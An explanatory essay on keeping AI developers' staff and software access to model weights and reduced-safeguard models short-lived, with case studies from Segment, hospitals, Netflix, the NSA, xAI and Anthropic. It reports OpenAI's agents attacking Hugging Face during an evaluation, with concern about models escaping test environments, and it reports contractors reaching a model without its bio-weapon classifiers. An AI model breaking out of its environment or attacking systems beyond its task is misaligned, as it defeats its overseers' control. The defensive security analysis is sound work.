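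Research projects rarely have reliable end dates. In early April 2026, Anthropic began a large security effort, the company reported in August. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Each team could return to its previous work only after meeting strict criteria, and most had done so by early summer.

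Many of these people presumably needed new permissions for a few months, though Anthropic doesn't describe what happened to their access. Nobody could have known the right end date in April, because the work ended when a team met its criteria. One solution is to link each grant to the project's record, so that closing the project ends its grants. A lead may forget to close the project, so the grants also need a maximum length.

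The sensitivity of what a grant covers can also change before the grant expires. If a company saves model Y's weights in a folder that held only model X, a grant length that was reasonable for X may be far too long for Y. Creating a separate resource for each new model avoids this, because nobody has access to it until they make a new request. Permission to query the ordinary version of a model becomes much less sensitive once the model is released, so that grant can reasonably expire on the release date. The version with reduced safeguards is still dangerous after release, so access to it needs a separate expiry date.

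### Efforts to reduce standing access

OpenAI and Anthropic both used expiring access before 2026, and both still needed to reduce standing access that year. OpenAI described expiring grants for sensitive resources in 2024. In a later job advertisement, *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, online in 2026, it sought a manager to "replace broad standing privilege with risk-tiered access". Routine work would remain fast, sensitive access would be time-bound, and break-glass access would be exceptional. The manager would also extend AccessManager to cover AI agents and build a catalogue of resources that lists each one's owner, sensitivity and use.

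The job advertisement describes what OpenAI wants to do, so it doesn't show how much of this OpenAI has done. OpenAI probably had some broad standing privilege when it posted the advertisement, because the job includes replacing it.

OpenAI began tightening its research environment in July, when its AI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. By August, the company was reporting in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had reconfigured the environment to "reduce standing privileges", among other changes. It doesn't specify whose privileges. Since the main concern was AI models escaping their test environments, the reduction may have applied mostly to software rather than to staff.

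Anthropic's May 2025 report describes high-privilege access that requires a colleague's approval and expires automatically. According to the report, the time limit leaves less access open for the security team to monitor. Anthropic also wrote that it was working to reduce exceptions to its controls. But in April 2026, some people and automated accounts still had standing access to systems containing model weights or customer data. A security effort that began that month reduced their number.

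Anthropic's statement is more specific than OpenAI's because it mentions both human accounts and systems that hold weights. It also fits the company's explanation that new infrastructure and the use of AI agents were growing faster than its defences. The automatic time limits of 2025 may have worked on the access they covered while standing access grew elsewhere, or some of the accounts may have been exceptions from the start.

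None of these statements includes a count or an outcome. A company could report a reduction whether its standing accounts fell from 400 to 390 or from 400 to 20. Even a large fall could be misleading if the same people can still request access. If 400 people have standing access and the company converts 360 of them to just-in-time access, standing accounts fall by 90 per cent, but all 400 people can still get in. To judge the change, an outsider would need the number of people with standing access and the number eligible to request access, before and after.

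Anthropic doesn't commit to these figures in its published plans. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated in October 2026, the company aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, but the public version has no target for standing access. Anthropic has withheld parts of the roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers. According to ai.rud.is, it has also redacted caveats on six of the ten weight-security controls in its August risk report without identifying which six. Hourly re-authentication is one of the ten, so outsiders can't tell whether that limit has exceptions.

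## How expiry dates lose their effect

Expiring access seems to work well when a company first introduces it. Li's *Access Service* describes the change at Segment, which makes software for managing customer data. Beforehand, 60 per cent of employees' privileged access had gone unused for 30 days. Segment then built a service that lets an engineer request one role for a limited time, with approval from a colleague who works closely with the system concerned. Afterwards, nobody had permanent access to a privileged role in the company's Amazon and Google cloud accounts, and the number of people with privileged access had fallen by 90 per cent.

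Segment was reporting on its own tool, and companies that tried a similar one and gave up are less likely to write about it. The security site ramimac.me lists case studies published since 2015, including ones from Coinbase and Spotify, but the list probably overrepresents successes for the same reason. A large initial fall is also weak evidence of what happens in the third year, when staff have renewed the same access many times and know the quickest way to keep it.

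### When nobody decides about a renewal

A researcher gets an email warning that her access ends on Friday. If renewing takes ten seconds and applying again later would take half an hour, renewing saves her time on average if the chance she will need the access again is greater than 1 in 180, so almost anyone who isn't certain they have finished will renew.

The approver is no more likely to stop her. He is in the same position as a reviewer who gets blamed only for removing access, and he also has a colleague waiting for his answer. Short grants also mean more decisions. If 40 people hold 14-day grants and keep renewing them, their approvers face about 1,040 requests a year, compared with 80 decisions in a twice-yearly review of the same people. Li gives the example of an overloaded approver who gets a request from someone called Kyle to "debug" something. The approver wonders who Kyle is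 and whether Kyle needs such a powerful role, then remembers his own work and approves the request.

Once staff renew access out of habit, renewal becomes as automatic as approval in a careless review. Expiry then no longer removes access from people who have moved on to other work but keep renewing. It still removes access from people who ignore the expiry warning, which a careless review would have left in place.

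A researcher can write a script that submits the same access request every fortnight. If the company also approves simple requests automatically, her access never ends and nobody checks whether she still needs it. There appear to be no published figures on how often staff do this. Segment built a milder form of automatic renewal into its access service, which extends a grant for an everyday role each time the holder uses it. This saves people a handful of requests a month, but a program that someone forgot to turn off could keep renewing their access. Segment doesn't offer this option for more sensitive roles, which need periodic approval.

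Web certificates are a large-scale example of frequent expiry leading to automation. A certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the genuine site, and it expires on a set date. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, started with a 90-day lifetime in 2015, partly to encourage site owners to automate renewal. The industry's maximum for publicly trusted certificates fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and is due to reach 47 in March 2029. A company with thousands of sites could hardly renew its certificates that often by hand.

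Missed certificate renewals have caused large outages. In December 2018, the British mobile network O2 lost its data service for most of a day, and Ericsson blamed an expired certificate in software it had supplied. An expired certificate also took down Microsoft Teams for several hours in February 2020.

Certificate expiry dates are still useful when renewal is automated, because the issuer's software checks whether the applicant controls the site's address. A script can prove that, but it can't prove that a researcher still needs a model unless the company keeps a reliable record of who works on which project. Outages from expired certificates are a poor guide to the disruption an expired staff grant would cause, since a lapsed grant usually stops one person, who notices at once and can ask for it back.

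### Long runs and broad requests

Training runs can last for months. If access expires after 30 days, the people looking after a 100-day run would have to renew theirs three times, and a lapse could leave nobody able to restart the run after a fault. After that happens once, the team will probably ask for the longest available term every time, or for a permanent exception.

An exception to an expiry date tends to outlast the reason for it. If it covers "the pretraining team", it will still apply when the team starts its next run, and new members will get it when they join. A narrower exception would name the run and the few people on call for it, and would end when the run does. Somebody has to keep that list up to date, but this is a small burden compared with an idle cluster.

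Frequent expiry also encourages people to ask for broader access. Segment's engineers request one role at a time, so someone who needed five narrow roles all year, in two-week grants, would make 130 requests, but only 26 for a single administrator role. Segment relies on its approvers to resist this, because they know the systems well enough to suggest a read-only role instead. They can also refuse to grant access for longer than the task requires. Li describes a planned feature that would let people select individual permissions, so that one request could cover several narrow needs.

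Some companies may grant broad access at first to get people used to expiry dates. Sherman (2023), in *Rolling out access hours at Temporal*, describes a software company's move to temporary access and advises others to start by giving users what they want, even if that is full administrator access every working day without approval. He warns that strict limits from the outset "will not go smoothly". This advice is reasonable for the first few months, but the company risks stopping there, with the same broad roles as before and an expiry date on each.

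### Emergency access as the everyday route

Hospitals have the longest experience with break-glass access. Many patient-record systems let clinicians open records they aren't normally authorized to view, after a warning and usually after entering a reason.

*From Legislation to Practice*, by Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, examines access to genetic reports at a large hospital in Porto. Portuguese law restricts access to genetic information, so the hospital gave only 11 doctors direct access to reports that contained it. Any other doctor saw a warning and could go back or continue. The system recorded the choice and emailed a weekly summary to the doctor's superior.

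Over 15 weeks in 2009, doctors outside the authorized group tried to open genetic reports 385 times. They continued past the warning 208 times, or 54 per cent. For half of these overrides, the doctor chose a preset reason about urgency, which the researchers thought needed more detail. For another 18 per cent, the doctor said they should belong to the group.

The warning turned some people back, although the researchers note that a few may have mistaken it for an error and tried several times. Its overall effect is harder to judge. Farinha and colleagues report that accesses fell from 21 per cent of the available genetic reports in 2008 to 14 per cent in the same weeks of 2009. The 2009 figure seems to include attempts that doctors abandoned, because all 471 attempts, including those by authorized doctors, come to 14 per cent of the 3,274 reports. Without the abandoned attempts, the fall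 would be larger. But the number of reports had tripled, and doctors presumably open old reports less often than new ones, so the percentage might have fallen even without the warning. The percentages imply that doctors outside the group opened roughly 190 reports before the change and 208 after it.

Elsewhere, overrides became routine. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the logs of a hospital that relied heavily on overrides and found them too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study, possibly of the same logs, in which about 45 per cent of the system's users had authorized themselves to open patient records, together covering about half of 100,000 records.

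When overrides are this common, nobody can check them all. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that looking for misuse was infeasible because the log was so large and the reasons recorded in it were so uninformative. According to *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), one American health system recorded more than four million accesses of all kinds in a week. The paper proposes using software to identify the reason for each access, so that people need to examine only the accesses left unexplained. An AI developer could similarly match each emergency activation to an incident record.

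These studies don't show how often AI researchers would override a limit. A hospital has to let almost any clinician override one, while an AI developer can restrict emergency access to the engineers on call. The developer would also have far fewer overrides, perhaps few enough for someone to read each one. But researchers would probably behave like clinicians when given a choice between a fast route and a slow one. If normal approval takes a day and emergency access takes a minute, a researcher with a deadline will be tempted to call the request an emergency.

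Frequent overrides can also mean the normal rules are wrong. The Porto doctors who said they belonged in the group may have been right. Rostad and Edsberg found the informative reasons in the log a useful starting point for redesigning ordinary access. If an AI developer finds the same engineer using emergency access every Thursday, it should find out what she uses it for and consider giving her a narrow, ordinary grant for that work.

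Following up each override seems to be easy and effective. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* describes a trial with 444 hospital employees who had opened the records of patients they weren't treating. The hospital emailed 219 of them a warning on the same day. Over about seven months, four of these (2 per cent) did it again, compared with 90 (40 per cent) of the 225 who got no warning. The trial wasn't randomized. Its subjects also had no permission to see the records, whereas an engineer who overuses emergency access may have a real task, though a warning would still let her know that somebody had noticed.

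Stricter designs slow the response to emergencies. Bistolfi and colleagues propose emergency accounts that have no permissions until several people approve a request, with an immediate alert to the security team. That works well for an operation such as copying weights, which can usually wait until two colleagues are awake, but less well for a failing training cluster. Segment and Google Cloud both rely on review afterwards. Segment has different approval rules for emergencies so that its service doesn't block an engineer in the middle of the night. During outages, Google Cloud lets its engineers use tools that access customer data directly, and a security team later audits the logged access.

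A company can also require overrides too often. In 2025, the American Medical Association advised hospitals against requiring one for every employee's medical record, because the extra steps take clinicians' time away from patients. It recommended the requirement only for employees who ask for it. The association represents doctors and gives their time a lot of weight, but overuse would also make staff take the warning less seriously.

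### Eligibility creep

A company can avoid most of these arguments by letting former holders switch their access back on. Google Cloud suggests this in its customer documentation. When its software finds that a role gives someone excessive permissions, an administrator can turn the role into a temporary, on-demand entitlement instead of revoking it. The advice is attractive because a mistake causes almost no disruption, since anyone who turns out to need the role can activate it and keep working.

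After an engineer's access expires, she can remain on the list of people eligible to turn it on again. If a company keeps everyone who ever held access on that list, it grows just as a list of standing grants would. If a team has 20 engineers who can copy model weights, and 20 people leave and 20 join each year, the list has 80 names after three years. On a typical afternoon, two people might have the permission switched on, the same number as on the first day, so a chart of active access would show no change. All 80 would meet Anthropic's February 2026 definition of sophisticated insiders, which counts people who can request time-limited access.

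A count of active access can leave out people who used it recently. At Segment, after the change, more people had used a privileged role in the previous 30 days than held one at the time of the count, because some grants had already expired. Li rightly presents this as a sign that the system works. It also means that the 90 per cent fall in holders overstates the fall in the number of people who used privileged access over a month. Li does not say how many people could have requested it.

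The list of people who receive automatic approval can include the whole company from the start. In a preview version of the *Cloud Access Control Policy* from Sourcegraph, a code-search company, nobody has access by default to the company's own cloud installations, but all staff can request read or elevated access and receive automatic approval. Elevated access includes permission to change databases. This may be reasonable for a company that wants every engineer to be able to fix a fault, but if the same rule covered the weights of an unreleased model, any employee could copy them after a single request.

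A second person's approval makes a long list of eligible people less dangerous, provided that the approver judges each request. At Segment, every normal request involves two people, and even a system's owner can't approve their own request. If approvers have stopped judging requests, approval only delays access by a few minutes. It is harder to see who is eligible when the list includes groups. *Enabling just-in-time access to Google Cloud resources* (2022) describes a tool that lets an administrator make a whole group eligible, so someone who joins the group for another reason becomes eligible too.

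### What a weak expiry date still does

Even careless use of temporary access shortens the time a stolen login is useful. Sherman points out that an employee who works 40 of the week's 168 hours needs access only 23.8 per cent of the time. At his previous employers, he could use his cloud access at night and at weekends. If a Temporal engineer requested all the access available to him every working day without thinking, a thief with his login would still lack that access for most of the week.

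Sherman also estimates a larger reduction, to 12.5 per cent of the original total hours of access, if half of the engineers need half of the company's cloud accounts for half of each day. He acknowledges that this is rough arithmetic, and he didn't measure how much access engineers requested. He also concedes that temporary access alone won't stop a persistent attacker, because someone who controls an engineer's laptop can wait until she switches her access on.

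An expiry date keeps access off between uses only if people switch access on for a few hours at a time. A researcher with a 90-day grant to query a model also has access on Sunday night, and many researchers work then before a launch. A long grant protects against theft only when people who have finished their work let their access lapse, so the protection disappears if they all renew.

Temporary access also leaves a record. Google Cloud tells administrators they can use it to audit how people used their access. With standing access, an investigator may find only an approval from two years ago. The record also makes unusual activity easier to spot, since nobody should be reading a model's weights when no grant is active. The reasons staff give for needing access are the weakest part of the record, as the hospitals found, but the times are useful even if every reason is "research".

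### Countermeasures and their costs

A company can start by changing how long it takes to renew access and how long it takes to restore lapsed access, since holders compare the two. If renewal takes five minutes and restoration takes ten, a holder saves time by renewing only when she thinks she will probably need the access. Quick restoration therefore discourages habitual renewal as much as a more demanding renewal form does. When restoration takes two days, people renew access even if they doubt they will need it.

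If each renewal takes five minutes, the researcher could spend that time writing a new reason for access. Rejecting text identical to the last request would stop the simplest scripts, but an AI model can write a new paragraph in seconds. Asking for the name of a planned experiment or training run would give the approver something to look up. The total time spent on renewals depends mostly on how long each grant lasts. Forty researchers making five-minute requests would spend about 87 hours a year in total if they renewed every 14 days, and about 13 hours if they renewed every 90 days.

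A cap on consecutive renewals eventually forces a proper decision. After three renewals, for example, the grant would end and the holder would have to reapply with her project lead's support. The cap is only a nuisance for people with a continuing need, so the new application should be able to lead to a longer grant for a narrower permission. People can evade a cap by letting a grant lapse for a day to restart the count. Counting total days of access in the past year prevents that.

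Requiring a different approver after the second renewal makes it harder for approvals between two colleagues to become routine. At Segment, the requester chooses one or more approvers from the system's list, which presumably makes it easier to find someone available but also lets the requester return to whoever asks the fewest questions. A company could have the software pick the approver for later renewals. The new approver will usually know less about the project, and if only a few people understand the model, there may be no other suitable approver. The new approver should at least see the reasons given for earlier requests and be able to ask the first approver about them.

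Tying a grant to the end of a job or project avoids most renewals, because the access lasts as long as the work. It also removes the main excuse for permanent exceptions. But people can define the work too broadly. A project called "model Y research" may never end, and a team that finds renewals annoying has a reason to define its project that way. Approvers would have to reject projects without a stated result or a plausible end date, which shifts some of the effort from renewals to project planning.

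Eligibility also needs to expire, perhaps every six months, with a manager deciding who stays on the list. Managers could come to renew eligibility out of habit too, though they would decide only twice a year, and for fewer people if the company has kept the list short. A more serious problem is that an engineer may discover during a night-time emergency that she is no longer eligible. The company can prevent this by taking emergency eligibility directly from the on-call rota, since only engineers on the rota get called. An engineer who leaves the rota then loses her eligibility automatically.

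A company can test whether its approvers are paying attention by planting requests that should be refused, just as it can test reviewers with planted errors. For example, it could submit a renewal for someone who has left the project, with that person's agreement, and cancel the access immediately if the approver grants it. No AI developer appears to have published the share of renewals that its approvers refuse.

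## Removing access on disuse, on a change of team, or all at once

Access reviews and renewals require someone to judge each grant, and people who judge many grants tend to approve them. A company can avoid much of that work by removing a person's access when they haven't used it for some time or when they move to another team. It can also remove everyone's access at once and let people reapply for what they need.

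### Removing what nobody uses

Netflix built a tool, Repokid, that removes unused permissions from applications running on Amazon's cloud, AWS. Farrow (2018) interviews one of its main developers in *Interview with Travis McPeak*. When someone at Netflix creates an application, the deployment tool gives it a role with the permissions that applications commonly need. Bengtson and McPeak, in *Reducing Risk of Credential Compromise @Netflix*, say this starting set covers 90 or 95 per cent of cases, so most applications begin with more than they need.

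Netflix's Repokid compares the permissions of an application's role with Amazon's records of what the application has used. By default, the tool ignores roles less than 90 days old, according to its documentation, *Repokid*. An administrator can schedule the removal of an older role's unused permissions, which by default can happen seven days later. Repokid rewrites the role without those permissions and saves the old version, so the administrator can restore it with one command.

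A developer who wants a permission back now gets it after a quick conversation with the security team, instead of the full review it used to carry out. McPeak reasons that the team can grant permissions freely because the developer will either use the permission or lose it again. This works for most permissions, but it is a poor argument for granting access to the weights of an unreleased model, because someone who wants to steal them needs access only once.

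Removing access on disuse leaves applications that nobody uses any more with no permissions. This might have removed the old test application's elevated access before the Microsoft breach, provided that nothing was still using that access.

Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes a more cautious system that covers people as well as software. It compares each holder's permissions with those they used in the last 90 days. A machine-learning model then identifies unused permissions the holder will probably need. For example, if people who use permissions A and B usually also use C, the system may suggest keeping C for someone who has used only A and B. The system recommends removing a role or replacing it with a narrower one, and an administrator decides. This leaves room for the usual rubber-stamping, although here access stays in place if the administrator does nothing.

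### How much these tools remove

McPeak gives no figures in the interview for how much access Repokid removed or how often it broke something. *Identifying & Reducing Permission Explosion in AWS* (Moolrajani, 2023), published by the vehicle-technology company Motive, reports that a quality assurance role used by the company's own staff had 763 permissions. Removing those for types of resource that nobody used left 618, and removing other unused permissions left 476. Removing rarely used permissions as well left 286, which is 63 per cent below the original total.

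These cuts apply to everyone who holds the role, so if one tester uses a permission, her colleagues keep it too, including any who have moved to other work. The last cut can also take away a permission that somebody uses all the time. Motive's score for a permission combines the share of days on which people used it with the share of the role's members who used it. If only one engineer in a team of 20 uses a permission, even daily use gives a score of at most 0.05. Motive would then count the permission as at least 95 per cent underused, and its weekly program cuts anything above 90 per cent. Moolrajani's solution is to give specialists smaller roles. Splitting one administrator role between teams reduced the average holder's permissions from 75 to 32.

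Amazon researchers have tried to avoid removing too much access. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of teaching assistants who can read everything in a course's storage. If a new rule allowed only the files in the log, the assistants couldn't read the next file a student handed in. The researchers' tool instead looks for the narrowest readable change to the existing rule that still allows every logged request, such as limiting it to the autumn term's folder. In tests on AWS roles, the tool cut the number of permitted actions by 99 per cent in the best case, and the new rules still allowed all the requests that the researchers had held back for testing. However, a task that comes up once a year may not appear in the logs.

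Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, treat the problem as one of prediction. They built rules from one period of AWS logs and tested them on the period immediately afterwards, using 4.7 million events in total. They measured two rates:

- the share of privileges people tried to use in the later period that the rules allowed, TP/(TP + FN)
- the share of privileges nobody used in the later period that the rules allowed anyway, FP/(FP + TN)

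Here TP is the number of privileges the rules allowed and people used, FN the number denied that people tried to use, FP the number allowed that nobody used, and TN the number denied that nobody tried to use. Good rules have a high first rate and a low second one. The method produced rules with fewer errors of both kinds than a role-based approach. But the second rate counts every unused privilege as an error, so an engineer's emergency access would count against the rules in any period without an emergency.

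### Where use and need differ

McPeak acknowledges that Repokid fails for applications that need a permission only occasionally. Netflix excludes these applications from automatic removal and reviews them by hand, and McPeak says there are relatively few of them. Staff at an AI developer probably have more permissions of this kind, because they recover damaged checkpoints or repeat old evaluations at irregular intervals.

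Removing a permission by mistake does the most harm when the holder needs it urgently. *Least Privilege is a Conversation* (fwd:cloudsec, 2026), the abstract of a conference talk, considers an engineer who is denied access during an incident because a role was recently restricted. The speaker proposes an AI agent that notices the denial, contacts the engineer and drafts a change to restore access, with background for a security reviewer. The abstract gives no results. Anyone using such a system for permissions on model weights would want the reviewer to check the change before it takes effect.

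Logs can also be too coarse. According to ramimac.me's *Steampipe + Access Advisor*, Amazon's last-used records covered only whole services when they began in 2015. A person who read one file counted as a user of the storage service, so the records couldn't show that she never deleted anything. Amazon began recording individual actions for the storage service in June 2020 and for three other services in April 2021. Security Boulevard's *Least privilege automated and gift wrapped for you* (2021) warned that the logs still omitted many actions, so a policy built from them could leave out permissions that an application needs. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) recommends loosening Amazon's automatically generated policies where they are too strict.

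At an AI developer, access may also be logged under the wrong user. If a researcher's training job runs under a service account, the storage log may show that account reading the weights every few hours and no activity by the researcher for months. A rule that removes unused access would then cut her off during the run. The company has to link each job to the person who started it before it can rely on the log.

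Google's recommender doesn't cover permissions set inside Kubernetes, the software OpenAI uses to run its research workloads. It also doesn't cover grants with conditions. An end date in Google Cloud is a condition, so customers can't use the recommender to find unused time-limited grants.

The most serious weakness of disuse rules is that they never catch stale access that somebody still uses. A researcher who left an evaluation project in March may keep querying its reduced-safeguard model because it answers questions that other models refuse, and each query makes her access look more necessary. D'Antoni and colleagues assume that their logs contain no malicious requests, on the grounds that companies often test applications privately before opening them to users. Staff accounts have no such trial period, so their logs may include misuse.

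A rule that removes idle access can count activity as use even when it doesn't show that a person needs the access. Google's system, for example, effectively counts all the permissions a program checks for as used, even if the program only checks whether an account holds them. A person who knows about the rule can keep her access by sending one query a month, which takes less effort than filling in a renewal form. A company could require a minimum amount of use, but it would then remove more of the permissions that people need only rarely.

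A rule that removes access after a period of disuse also leaves stale access open until that period ends. The right length for the period depends on how often people need the permission. For permission to copy weights, which few tasks require, 90 days is probably too long.

### Removing access when someone moves

A change of team can trigger the removal of old access, even if it is still in use. When the personnel system records a transfer, software could set each of the person's existing grants to end in two weeks and send a list of them to the person and to their old and new managers. Any access the person still needed would require a new approval with a reason, and the rest would end.

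The two weeks let her finish old work and answer questions from her successor. They also reduce the harm from a list that nobody understands, since she can ask for a permission back while her former colleagues still remember what it does.

For the invented researcher who joined three teams in 18 months, a transfer rule would have cut surplus grants from seven to one, provided that she asked to keep only what she needed. Without any removal, she held ten grants and needed three. Under the rule, she would have ended with four. She would have kept permission to query the reduced-safeguard version of model X, which her safety work required, and received three new grants for model Y. The rule would not have prevented one of the new grants from being surplus, because it came with a broad role in her new team.

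If the personnel system lists all three teams as "Research", nobody records a transfer and the rule removes nothing. This is probably common in research organizations, where someone may help with an evaluation for six weeks, spend half her time on a training run and start on a third project after a conversation with a colleague. Such a rule would have applied to the 150 or so Anthropic engineers who moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026 only if someone had recorded the move as a transfer.

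People's work can also change without a change of team. Moolrajani describes how Motive grew from 50 engineers who worked on everything to 500 who worked on specific areas. As five teams became 20, the company kept using the old roles because they gave people the access they needed. An engineer whose job narrowed over those years might never have changed teams.

### Project lists as a signal

A list of each project's members shows who is working on which research better than a personnel file does. Netflix uses something similar for staff access. Its credential service, ConsoleMe, checks an identity service that combines personnel data with group memberships. A developer can get credentials to act as a particular application only if she belongs to a group with permission to do so. The credentials last an hour at most, but a program on her laptop can renew them automatically. Each renewal presumably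 repeats the membership check, so removing her from the group would end her access within about an hour.

An AI developer could tie model access to project lists in the same way, with a handover period for people who leave. But somebody has to take them off the list. People want to stay on a list that gives them access, and a project lead gains little by removing a friendly colleague who might help again. Unless the lead has some other reason to keep the list accurate, it could grow just as the permissions did.

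Computing budgets might give a project lead a reason to keep the membership list current. If the project pays for the chips its members use, the lead will notice when someone charges unrelated work to it. On-call rotas are also fairly reliable, because people complain when they get calls about a system they no longer work on. A mailing list is a poor choice, since staying on one takes no effort and former members often like to follow the news.

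Changes in activity could reveal some moves that the lists miss. Netflix has software that learns which applications each employee uses and flags unfamiliar ones as possible signs of abuse. The same data could show that a researcher has stopped submitting jobs for model X and begun submitting them for model Y. Sanders and Yue point out that someone who changes position will probably need very different privileges from those in her earlier logs. A sudden change in her activity is therefore a good time to ask whether she still needs her older permissions, even those she used last week. They shouldn't be removed automatically, because she may be working on both models.

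### Starting again from zero

In a full reset, everyone loses access at once and has to request what they need, so nobody has to detect team changes or idle permissions. But the requests all arrive together, while work has stopped. Suppose 400 staff each hold ten grants and need three. If they request only what they need, approvers receive 1,200 requests, which take 100 hours at five minutes each. If they request everything back, approvers receive 4,000 requests, which take about 333 hours. Under that pressure, approvers would be tempted to approve everything.

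The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried a partial reset in 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden leaked classified documents. The main account is the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), which was secret until a freedom-of-information request led to the release of a redacted version in June 2017 (Government Executive, 2017).

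The NSA began 40 security initiatives after the leak. The auditors examined seven, two of which were meant to reduce the number of privileged users and data transfer agents. Privileged users can do more on a system than ordinary work requires, such as configuring it. Data transfer agents may move data on or off a system using removable media such as USB drives. The NSA reset both groups.

| | Privileged users | Data transfer agents |
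|---|---|---|
| Earlier record | manual spreadsheet that officials no longer had | manual list that had become corrupted |
| Who had to reapply | some of the users | all of them |
| When | July to September 2013 | January to March 2014 |
| When the NSA recorded the reduction as complete | July 2013 | March 2014 |
| What happened next | numbers rose consistently | numbers rose over the next 12 months |

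The NSA's deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the agency had "arbitrarily removed" privileged access from a group of users. These users had to email a justification to get it back, and he said the NSA considered each justification before restoring access. Several users confirmed that they had lost their access and reapplied. The remaining privileged users kept their access.

Before the reset, the NSA had no reliable count of the people with privileged access or of its data transfer agents. It had reported a figure for privileged access to the Director of National Intelligence's office in June 2013 but couldn't support it when the auditors asked. Officials also couldn't document how many people lost access. For data transfer agents, the agency calculated its claimed reduction by subtracting the number of requests it received from its own unsupported estimate of the earlier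 total.

The Department of Defense Inspector General concluded that the NSA had not reduced the number of people in either group. The resets had produced the first usable counts, and the auditors thought the agency should have started reducing from there, but it treated the counts as the end result. The numbers are redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether the later totals exceeded the true pre-leak totals.

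The rise doesn't prove that people regained access they didn't need. The NSA told the auditors that its mission requirements changed daily, and some users may have reapplied late because they needed the access only occasionally. The auditors credited the agency with a separate initiative that removed privileged access from system administrators who didn't need it. But they recommended that the NSA make its approvers follow consistent procedures and that it periodically compare the number of people with access to the number its work required. Without those steps, nobody could tell how much of the increase was justified.

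A reset seems to deal with the access people already have but do little about how they get more. If approvers go on granting access as before and nothing removes it, excess access will build up again. The deputy chief information officer also said the data transfer reset was meant to identify and vet everyone who held the authority, not to reduce their number. By that standard it may have succeeded, even though the NSA had listed it as a reduction.

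### OpenAI's restoration of paused workloads

OpenAI did something comparable with software in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI says it restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then checked whether each workload could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes.

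In mid-August many workloads were still on hold. Most of the concern was about Astra, an unreleased model that might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. Astra workloads and others related to hacking had to meet the strictest requirements, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. The company says that meeting its new standards was very costly and delayed research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the measures as part of a broader tightening, not just a response to the breach.

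This was a reset of workloads, meaning jobs that run models, and OpenAI doesn't say that any employee had to reapply for access. A researcher whose evaluation was on hold may have kept all her permissions. The decisions were also easier to check than decisions about staff access, because an engineer can test whether a workload is isolated from the internet but has no similar test for whether a colleague still needs a model.

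OpenAI's order of restoration would suit staff access too. A developer could restore access for safety work and running systems first, and let less urgent requests wait until approvers had time to read them. It could also limit the reset to the most dangerous permissions. If 30 people can copy a model's weights and all 30 have to reapply, an approver who spends five minutes on each request will need two and a half hours. Before the reset, the company should save a dated list of the 30 so that it can count how many have the permission a year later.

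## Keys, exemptions and AI agents that keep access

A list of people who can copy a model's weights may leave out programs that can also copy them. A training job reads checkpoints, a test script queries the model overnight, and an AI agent may do both. A project member sets up this access, which can continue after their own permission ends.

Programs often identify themselves with an API key, a long secret string that they send with each request to a service. The service accepts the key in place of a login, so anyone with a copy can use it.

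Some keys use the current permissions of the person who created them, so removing a grant from her also removes it from the key. Other keys carry their own list of permissions, which stays the same when hers change. A key to a service account is the hardest to deal with because it identifies only the account. A researcher who copied it into her own script can keep using it after she leaves the team.

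The table shows typical arrangements, though real systems vary.

| What carries the access | Effect of removing her grant | What a review of her access shows |
|---|---|---|
| Key that acts as her | the key loses the permission too | the permission, but not the key |
| Key with its own permissions | none | usually nothing |
| Key to a service account | none | nothing under her name |
| Filter exemption on her account | often none, because another system stores it | permission to query the model, but not the exemption |
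| Agent using her login | the agent loses access when the service next checks | the permission, but not the agent |
| Agent with its own account | none | nothing under her name |

A review organized by employee could therefore remove all seven of the hypothetical researcher's surplus access grants but miss a script she wrote during her months in evaluations. If the script runs under the team's service account, it can still query the reduced-safeguard version of model X every night.

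The company has to replace a service account's key to cut off everyone who might have copied it. Any program still using the old key then stops working, so teams tend to put off the replacement. Keys that last an hour and renew automatically limit the damage from theft, but a forgotten script keeps renewing its key for as long as the service account has the permission.

### The leaked xAI key

KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accidentally published a private key on the code-sharing site GitHub. GitGuardian, a company that scans code for exposed secrets, warned the employee on 2 March 2025. The key still worked 59 days later, on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team directly.

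xAI told GitGuardian to report the problem through its bug bounty programme, which handles flaws that outsiders find. A few hours later the repository containing the key was gone from GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity doesn't say when xAI cancelled the key, or whether it did. Deleting the repository wouldn't have been enough, because anyone who had already copied the key could have gone on using it.

GitGuardian found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models. They included an unreleased version of the Grok chatbot, a development version, and a model apparently trained on data from SpaceX, another of Musk's companies. According to GitGuardian, the key worked "with the identity of the user", so it presumably gave access to every model the employee could query. A key restricted to the models the employee's program used might have exposed far fewer.

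An access review probably wouldn't have caught this. The employee still worked at xAI and may have needed all those models, so a reviewer who didn't know the key was public could reasonably have approved the access. An end date on the key would have helped. The key existed by 2 March, so if xAI's keys had lasted 30 days, it would have expired by 1 April.

It would also have helped to send the first warning to the security team as well as the employee. KrebsOnSecurity later reported a similar leak, in which a Mr Elez accidentally published a different xAI key that let anyone query more than four dozen models.

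### The key that Anthropic's contractors obtained

The contractors who used Mythos Preview without authorization in April 2026 worked for Anthropic's data-labelling vendors, so a review of employees wouldn't have listed them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic heard about the breach from an outside tip. A key let the contractors use models unrelated to their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks. They could reach Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks, without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons.

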